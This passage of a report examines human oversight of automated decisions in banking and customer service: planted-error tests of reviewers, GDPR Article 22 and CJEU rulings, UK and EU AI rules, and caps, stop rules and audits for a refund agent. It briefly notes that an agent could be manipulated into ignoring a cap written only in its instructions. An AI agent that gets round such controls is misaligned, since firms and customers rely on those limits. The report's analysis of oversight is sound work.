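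Another reply is that catching errors isn't the only purpose of oversight. *Better together*, an article on the European Union's AI Act, connects human oversight with accountability, empathy and preventing discrimination. On this view, a customer who has lost her job may be better off explaining it to a loan officer, even if the officer makes as many mistakes as the software. HIIG, a German research institute that studied lending, considers human judgement indispensable in ambiguous credit cases. These are good reasons to keep people involved, but an employee clicking through 400 files a day doesn't offer customers accountability or empathy. Staff need time to listen and the power to change the outcome.

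Green wrote about governments, and his argument applies only partly to firms. A bank has a financial reason to check whether its reviewers catch errors, at least when it pays for those errors. The public doesn't vote on a bank's refund software, so a regulator or an outside auditor would have to replace the democratic approval that Green calls for. His demand for evidence that oversight works applies more easily to firms, because they can collect that evidence themselves.

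### What a falling override rate means

Many firms already count overrides, but the number is ambiguous. Suppose a bank's reviewers overrode 300 of every 10,000 decisions in January and 100 in June, and that every override was correct. In January the system made 500 errors and the reviewers caught 60% of them. The June figure has at least two possible explanations:

| | Errors by the system | Share caught | Overrides | Errors that reached customers |
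|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 500 | 60% | 300 | 200 |
| June, if the system improved | 167 | 60% | 100 | 67 |
| June, if reviewers stopped paying attention | 500 | 20% | 100 | 400 |

A manager who sees only the override rate can't tell why it fell. It may have fallen because the bank made overrides more laborious, or because the latest cases are easier. A high rate isn't proof of good review either. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals often went against the AI and earned no more than those who worked without it.

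The bank can distinguish the two explanations by planting errors. It takes 50 cases whose correct outcome it knows, gives each a wrong recommendation, and mixes them into the ordinary work. Reviewers should find about 30 of the planted errors if they still catch 60% of errors, and about ten if they catch 20%. With 50 planted cases, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The bank can then estimate how many errors the system made by dividing the number of correct overrides by the share of planted errors caught, which here gives 100 / 0.6 = 167 or 100 / 0.2 = 500.

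The bank also has to include cases with correct recommendations and known outcomes, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. The bank must remove the planted cases before any letter or payment goes out, so that the test doesn't harm a customer.

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) sets out a similar procedure for testing scientific judgement. It starts with a verified answer, introduces one known change, and compares reviews made after a neutral request with reviews made after an explicit instruction to audit the work. A bank could use the same comparison to find out why its reviewers miss errors. If they find the planted error only when told to look for one, they have the ability but weren't paying attention. If they still miss it, they probably need better information or training.

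Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and tested AI systems on them. The best system caught 71. Every system missed the same seven errors, all made by deleting information rather than inserting a mistake. A bank that tested its staff only with wrong amounts would learn little about whether they notice a missing address.

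Planting errors to test reviewers can also change how they review. In a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues mixed images with known answers into the ordinary work and gave people feedback on them. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the ordinary images. When the share among the feedback images was raised from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the ordinary work. Frequent planted errors might therefore keep a bank's reviewers alert, but could also lead them to reject more correct decisions. If the bank then stops planting errors, its reviewers may go back to missing more real ones, in which case their last test score would overstate how many they catch.

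## Oversight arrangements in law, supervision and system design

European law restricts a bank's freedom to remove human reviewers from decisions that seriously affect customers, even if its tests show that the reviewers catch only a fifth of the system's errors and it would rather spend the money on better software. Financial supervisors mostly require firms to stay in control of their systems and leave them some choice about how.

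### Solely automated decisions in EU law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The automatic refusal of an online credit application is one such decision.

A firm may still fully automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the customer, if a law authorises it and protects the customer's interests, or if the customer explicitly consents. When the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must let the customer give her side, contest the decision and have a person intervene.

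A dispute over the German credit agency SCHUFA tested what counts as a decision. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held, it told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights. It also argued that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

*Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), treats the calculation of a credit score as a decision in itself when a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

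If only the bank had counted as making the decision, the customer would have had no explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have had to give one, and the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The CJEU also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a firm can break it even if no customer complains.

A credit score can therefore fall under Article 22 even when a loan officer signs the decision. Suppose officers refuse 980 of every 1,000 applicants with low scores. In practice, the score has determined nearly all of these outcomes. If the officers studied the applicants' income and refused only 600, the agency could more easily argue that people had made the decisions. The court set no percentage, so an agency whose clients refuse 800 can't be sure whether Article 22 applies to its scores.

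### What the firm has to explain

In 2025 the CJEU considered how automated credit assessments must be explained to customers. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how.

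Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because few customers could understand it. The CJEU suggested that a firm could tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. For example, it might tell her that she would have got the contract if the firm had not recorded an unpaid bill from 2023. If she had in fact paid that bill, she would know what to contest.

Firms object that explanations can reveal trade secrets. Under the ruling, a firm that wants to withhold information for this reason must give it to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the firm's interests against the customer's. A country can't simply exclude trade secrets from the customer's right of access.

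Explaining a decision can cost more than a firm earns from a small contract, but firms have to explain only when someone asks. If an explanation costs €50 in staff time and one in 100 refused customers asks for one, the average cost is 50 cents per refusal. A dispute over trade secrets would cost far more.

### The UK's replacement for Article 22

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK version of Article 22. The new rule has applied to decisions since 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

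A UK firm no longer needs one of the EU's three exceptions to automate most decisions that significantly affect customers. It must instead tell the customer about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. A UK bank can therefore usually let software refuse a loan application and involve a person only if the applicant asks afterwards.

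The safeguards apply when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in a significant decision. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data-protection law, published draft guidance on the phrase in March 2026. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM stands for automated decision-making) sets several conditions. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision while it can still change;
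- have the authority to alter it;
- understand the system's logic and limitations;
- consider the data behind the decision.

The ICO's test for human involvement applies to every case. A genuine review before the decision takes effect meets the test. Spot checks aren't sufficient because they leave some customers' cases unchecked, and designing the system or entering the data doesn't count either. Supervision also fails the test for any case that nobody opens before the decision takes effect.

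The rule doesn't cover every automated action that affects a customer. A shop's payment system that rejects a type of card the shop never accepts is only applying a choice a person has already made. Freezing a bank account over suspected fraud can be a significant decision. The same decision may matter much more to some people than to others, so the ICO advises firms that can't reliably tell who those people are to apply the safeguards to everyone.

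The details may still change. According to Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment*, final guidance is expected later in 2026, followed by a statutory code of practice. Ministers can also specify in regulations what counts as meaningful human involvement.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates systems according to their use, and sets its strictest general duties for uses it classes as high-risk. High-risk uses include assessing individuals' creditworthiness, but not detecting financial fraud, setting shop prices, handling ordinary refunds or offering customers discounts for staying with a telecoms operator.

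The European Commission's *Article 14* requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. The article also covers the power to override or reverse an output, and to halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar.

Awareness of automation bias may not help much if the bank's procedures make it harder to disagree with the system than to agree. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal paper, argues that the Act focuses on the companies that provide AI systems and so doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The software supplier can put a warning on the screen, but the bank decides how much time the officer has to review each case.

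These duties don't yet apply to credit systems. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

The rules for credit scoring and some other uses of AI will now start on 2 December 2027, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. Those for high-risk AI built into regulated products will start on 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. FEDIL says the delay is meant to give the EU time to prepare technical standards, guidelines and national authorities. The credit scoring delay gives firms 16 more months to prepare but makes borrowers wait that much longer for the protection, although Article 22 of the GDPR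 still applies to their loans in the meantime.

### The right to reach a person

Data-protection law gives customers access to a person after certain important decisions, but it doesn't help much when a customer only wants to ask about a £40 charge and the chatbot keeps repeating itself. Consumer law can fill that gap by regulating the customer-service channel rather than the decision.

Spain adopted a customer-service law, Law 10/2025, in December 2025. It bars companies from relying only on automated answering and lets customers ask for a person. The law covers telecoms operators and other providers of basic services, as well as large companies in other sectors, including the biggest retailers. Banks also have separate rules on handling complaints.

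In 2025, US senators introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act. If it became law as introduced, businesses would have to tell customers when they are dealing with AI and, on request, transfer them to a person based in the United States. The bill specifies the person's location because it is also meant to keep jobs from moving abroad.

A customer's right to speak to a person reduces the firm's savings from automation, because customers who would have given up on the chatbot speak to an employee instead. A firm can also easily weaken the right without violating it, by offering a person but leaving the customer on hold for an hour. A limit on waiting times makes that harder, but forces the firm to keep enough staff for busy days.

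### What financial supervisors expect

According to The Business Times, Ruta Merkeviciute, the European Banking Authority's head of digital finance, said in May 2026 that when banks use AI to assess credit, staff should check the results at several points, not only at the end of a long chain of AI steps. The authority was meeting national supervisors to make sure that banks' oversight was adequate.

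Checks on intermediate steps can catch mistakes that are invisible in the final output. Suppose one system reads an applicant's payslip, another estimates what she can afford and a third recommends a loan. If the first reads a monthly income of €2,100 as €21,000, the estimate and the recommendation will both be consistent with the wrong figure, so an employee who sees only the final summary may notice nothing odd. Comparing the payslip with the extracted number would reveal the mistake at once.

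More checks also cost more. At $4 each, four checks would cost $16 a case, compared with $6 for a person to decide the whole case in the worked examples. A bank could save money only by making each check very short or by reserving all four for large loans. If a file also waits two hours before each check, a proposal that software could draft in 15 minutes takes a full working day.

Sebastien de Brouwer, deputy chief executive of the European Banking Federation, told Bloomberg that tighter oversight could leave Europe's banks with higher costs than their competitors. He also said that nobody in Europe wanted "no rules at all". His federation represents banks, so his warning about costs is unsurprising, but the arithmetic above suggests he has a point if supervisors demand the same checks for every case.

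UK financial regulation puts more weight on responsibility for results. Named senior managers answer for the parts of a firm they run, and according to a law-firm article on Mondaq, regulators and customers will probably hold them responsible for the AI models their firms use. This gives a senior manager a personal reason to find out whether the reviewers are reading the files. But knowledge of a system is often split between technology, operations, compliance and risk departments, according to the same article. The manager who answers for a faulty refund system may therefore not see the figures that would reveal the fault.

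US bank supervisors took a different approach in their 2011 guidance on model risk. Its central idea is "effective challenge", meaning critical review of a model by informed people with enough independence and influence to get it changed. They review the model as a whole, so a bank could satisfy this principle without anyone looking at an individual customer's case. This review could have shown a car lender that its software had not been trained on data from a pandemic, which an underwriter approving one loan at a time might not notice.

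The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. Firms would list their uses of AI, assess the risk of each by its possible impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it, and apply stronger controls where the risk is greater. A low-risk decision such as a $20 refund would therefore not need four checks, but the approach depends on firms rating their own systems honestly.

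Firms also complain that they can't tell what the rules require. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the UK guidance, cites a survey in which 34% of larger UK firms named regulatory compliance as a main barrier to adopting AI. This suggests that rules affect firms' plans, but it doesn't show that the burden of the rules outweighs the harm they prevent. Some of these firms may want clearer rules rather than fewer.

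### Limits, handovers and stops

Supervisors rarely specify how a system should hand over a case or shut itself down, so firms have to design this themselves. Financial firms in a 2025 survey described on Mondaq reported using performance monitoring, backup systems, "soft blocks" and "kill switches". The survey does not show whether these controls work.

The table lists nine measures. Most of the evidence comes from failures where a measure was missing, so it shows why a firm might want that measure more clearly than it shows how much harm the measure prevents.

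| Measure | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-tiered autonomy | A costly decision gets no more attention than a trivial one | Staff time on high-risk cases | Simulation of metal pricing, in which dividing quotes between people and a model did best |
| Value cap | One very large mistake, or a runaway total | Large valid claims wait | Knight Capital's limit, which couldn't block orders |
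| Confidence threshold | The system decides cases it can't judge | Staff time; confident mistakes still get through | Simulations; depends on accurate confidence scores |
| Early escalation | An employee takes over after the customer has lost patience | More conversations for staff | Alibaba's trial, though nobody randomised the timing |
| Sample audit | A fault runs unnoticed | Wages for checking correct decisions | Probability calculations; planted-error tests |
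| Staged release | A new fault reaches every customer at once | Slower launch | Investigations of failed software and network changes |
| Automatic stop | Damage grows faster than people can react | False alarms and difficult restarts | Knight Capital and AT&T |
| Reversible action | The money or goods have gone before anyone finds the fault | Honest customers wait | Amazon's cancelled penny orders |
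| Retained staff | Nobody can take over | Wages and training | Scarce underwriters during COVID-19 |

*Risk-tiered autonomy* gives a system more freedom where mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo. A telecoms operator might let an agent restart a customer's router without supervision, change the customer's tariff under an employee's supervision, and reroute a city's traffic only with approval. The operator should set the tiers by how much damage a mistake could do, not by past success. Rogers' risk algorithm relied on past success and misjudged the risk.

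A *value cap* works best when the payment software enforces it. If the cap is only a sentence in the agent's instructions, a misunderstanding or a manipulative customer could lead the agent to ignore it. The payment software would reject a $900 refund even if the agent had approved it. A second employee should approve any increase in the cap, for the same reason that Knight needed a second technician.

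*Confidence thresholds* send a case to a person when the system's confidence score falls below a set level. They are hard to use with language models, which can produce the words "I don't know" but may not produce them in the right cases. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, made a stronger claim to Parliament in 2025. She said that such a model cannot say "I don't know", which is not literally true, and compared it to an unreliable research assistant who is trying to please (Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025)).

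A firm can test a confidence threshold before relying on it. It takes 1,000 past cases that the system scored at 95% confidence or higher and counts the correct decisions. If 900 are correct, the threshold lets through 100 mistakes, when the scores imply at most 50. The firm should repeat the test after the supplier changes the model.

*Early escalation* needs a trigger that occurs before the customer gets angry. A chatbot could transfer a customer to staff when she rejects the same answer for the second time, rather than wait for software to detect frustration. A third answer would have satisfied some of these customers, so staff would take over some conversations that didn't need them.

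*Staged release* means giving a new system a small share of cases before it gets the rest. It reveals faults only if the new part is in use and somebody is watching. Knight's staged installation gave no warning because the new code wasn't used until the last day.

An *automatic stop* needs a tested restart procedure, as AT&T's outage showed. A bank that freezes its refunds can restart more easily than AT&T could, but it should still release the backlog gradually in case the fault remains.

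*Reversible actions* can favour either the bank or the customer. If the bank holds a disputed $180 for two days while it checks for faults, an honest customer has to wait. If it credits the account at once and reserves the right to take the money back, an honest customer doesn't wait, but the bank may never recover the money from a thief.

### A plan for a refund agent

Suppose an online shop wants an AI agent to decide refund requests. It gets about 1,000 requests a day for $100 or less, spread over ten hours. The agent normally approves 80% of them at an average of $35, so it pays out $28,000 a day. All the figures are illustrative. The shop sets four rules:

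1. **Cap per refund.** The agent decides requests of up to $100. An employee decides larger ones. The shop adds together all the requests on one order, so that a customer can't split a $300 claim into three.
2. **Daily total.** Once the agent has paid out $40,000 in a day, an employee must approve any further refund.
3. **Stop rule.** Every hour, separate software counts how many of the latest 100 requests the agent refused. The usual number is about 20. If it is above 35 or below six, the agent stops and staff get an alert.
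4. **Random audit.** Each day an employee checks 15 randomly chosen approvals and 15 randomly chosen refusals. At $4 a check, this costs $120.

The cap on the daily total limits the shop's losses if the agent malfunctions. If a fault made the agent pay a $100 refund every second, the shop would lose $360,000 an hour with only the cap per refund. The daily cap would stop the agent after 400 such payments, in less than seven minutes.

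Neither limit protects a customer whom the agent wrongly refuses. If an update makes the agent turn down a quarter of the valid requests it used to approve, refusals rise from about 20 in every 100 to about 40. The stop rule then has an 82% chance of stopping the agent at the first hourly count and a 97% chance of stopping it by the second. Until it is stopped, the agent wrongly refuses about 20 customers an hour.

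Even if the agent had no fault, chance would stop it about once every 20 months. Stops would actually be more frequent, because requests aren't independent. If the shop sold a batch of broken kettles, hundreds of valid claims would arrive together and refusals could fall below six. Staff would then have to look into the alert and restart the agent.

The stop rule would usually miss a smaller fault. If the agent wrongly refused 5% of valid requests, refusals would rise only to about 24 in 100, and the rule would have less than a 1% chance of stopping the agent in any given hour. Each day, 40 customers would be denied refunds they were owed.

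The audit is much better at finding this fault. Of the day's 240 refusals, 40 are wrong, so a random sample of 15 has about a 94% chance of including at least one. If the employee recognises 60% of wrong decisions, the chance of spotting one is 79% on the first day and 96% within two days. Thirty checks spread at random over all 1,000 decisions would give only a 52% chance on the first day. The shop should therefore check a larger share of refusals than of other decisions, and adjust for this when estimating the overall error rate.

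Very rare errors need far more checks. If a share e of all decisions is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n decisions contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − e)^n

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, the shop needs to check 299 cases if the error rate is 1%, or 2,995 if it is 0.1%, the rate in Lonkar's calculation. At 30 checks a day, drawn from all decisions, this takes 10 or 100 days and costs $1,196 or $11,980. These numbers assume that the employee recognises every error. If she recognises 60%, the shop needs to check 498 or 4,992 cases.

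At a steady 1% error rate, 299 cases contain three errors on average, so the shop should look for a rise above the usual number rather than treat a single error as a sign that something has broken. The same formula applies to a staged release. If the agent starts with 5% of requests, or 50 a day, an error that affects 1% of cases has only a 63% chance of appearing in a two-day trial, and the shop needs six days to raise that to 95%.

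The plan also needs people to take over when the agent stops. At six minutes a request, handling all 1,000 daily requests by hand takes 100 hours, or about 13 employees on eight-hour shifts. If the shop has kept three employees, they can decide 240 requests a day, and a two-day stop leaves 1,520 customers waiting. The old rule-based software could reduce the queue by approving the simplest returns, and it wouldn't have the same fault as the agent.

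The shop still saves money with these controls in place. People would cost it $4,000 a day at $4 a request, while an agent would cost $500 at $0.50 a request. Keeping three employees at $40 an hour adds $960 a day, and they can do the audit and spend the rest of their time on the larger refunds. The shop therefore saves $2,540 a day, before counting the cost of mistakes. This is only a hypothetical calculation, and a real shop would have to test whether its faults resemble the ones in the example.

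### Nominal signatures and mandatory reviewers

The shop's audit wouldn't count as meaningful human involvement under the ICO's draft guidance, because most customers' cases go unchecked. An employee who clicked "approve" on all 1,000 decisions might look more compliant while catching fewer faults.

Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes the ICO's advice that reviewers shouldn't "routinely" apply a system's recommendation. It is hard to prove that a reviewer is doing so. If the software is right in 98% of cases, a perfect reviewer would override it about four times in 200 files, while a reviewer who never opens a file would not override it at all.

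Firms' own descriptions don't establish whether staff really make the decisions either. The ICO's draft assessment cites research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs and only 2% reported no oversight. It also notes that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support" rather than automated decision-making. For some, this is accurate because their staff really do decide. But a firm that uses the label also avoids having to provide the safeguards, so it has a reason to choose it in doubtful cases.

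The UK's approach relies less on human sign-off and more on customers challenging decisions, which few may do. Suppose a bank fully automates 10,000 decisions and gets 500 wrong, all against the customer. If 5% of those customers contest the decision and all win, the bank corrects 25 mistakes. Reviewers who caught 60% of the errors beforehand would correct 300. Clear explanations could narrow the gap by showing more customers that they have a case, but customers who struggle most to understand the explanation would still be the least likely to contest the decision.

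Strictly requiring a person to decide can also lead to worse decisions. At the large US car lender, a law requiring an underwriter to decide every application would have meant less profitable loans and more defaults. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) recognises that automation can reduce variation between human decision-makers, although its errors can spread quickly to large numbers of people.

The same duty could have helped borrowers in 2020, when analysts adapted to the pandemic faster than the software did. A fixed rule can't suit both periods. Article 22 allows some flexibility through its exceptions, and the UK rule allows more, but neither mentions the share of errors that reviewers catch. A supervisor could ask for that figure, which a bank could measure by planting known errors in its reviewers' work.
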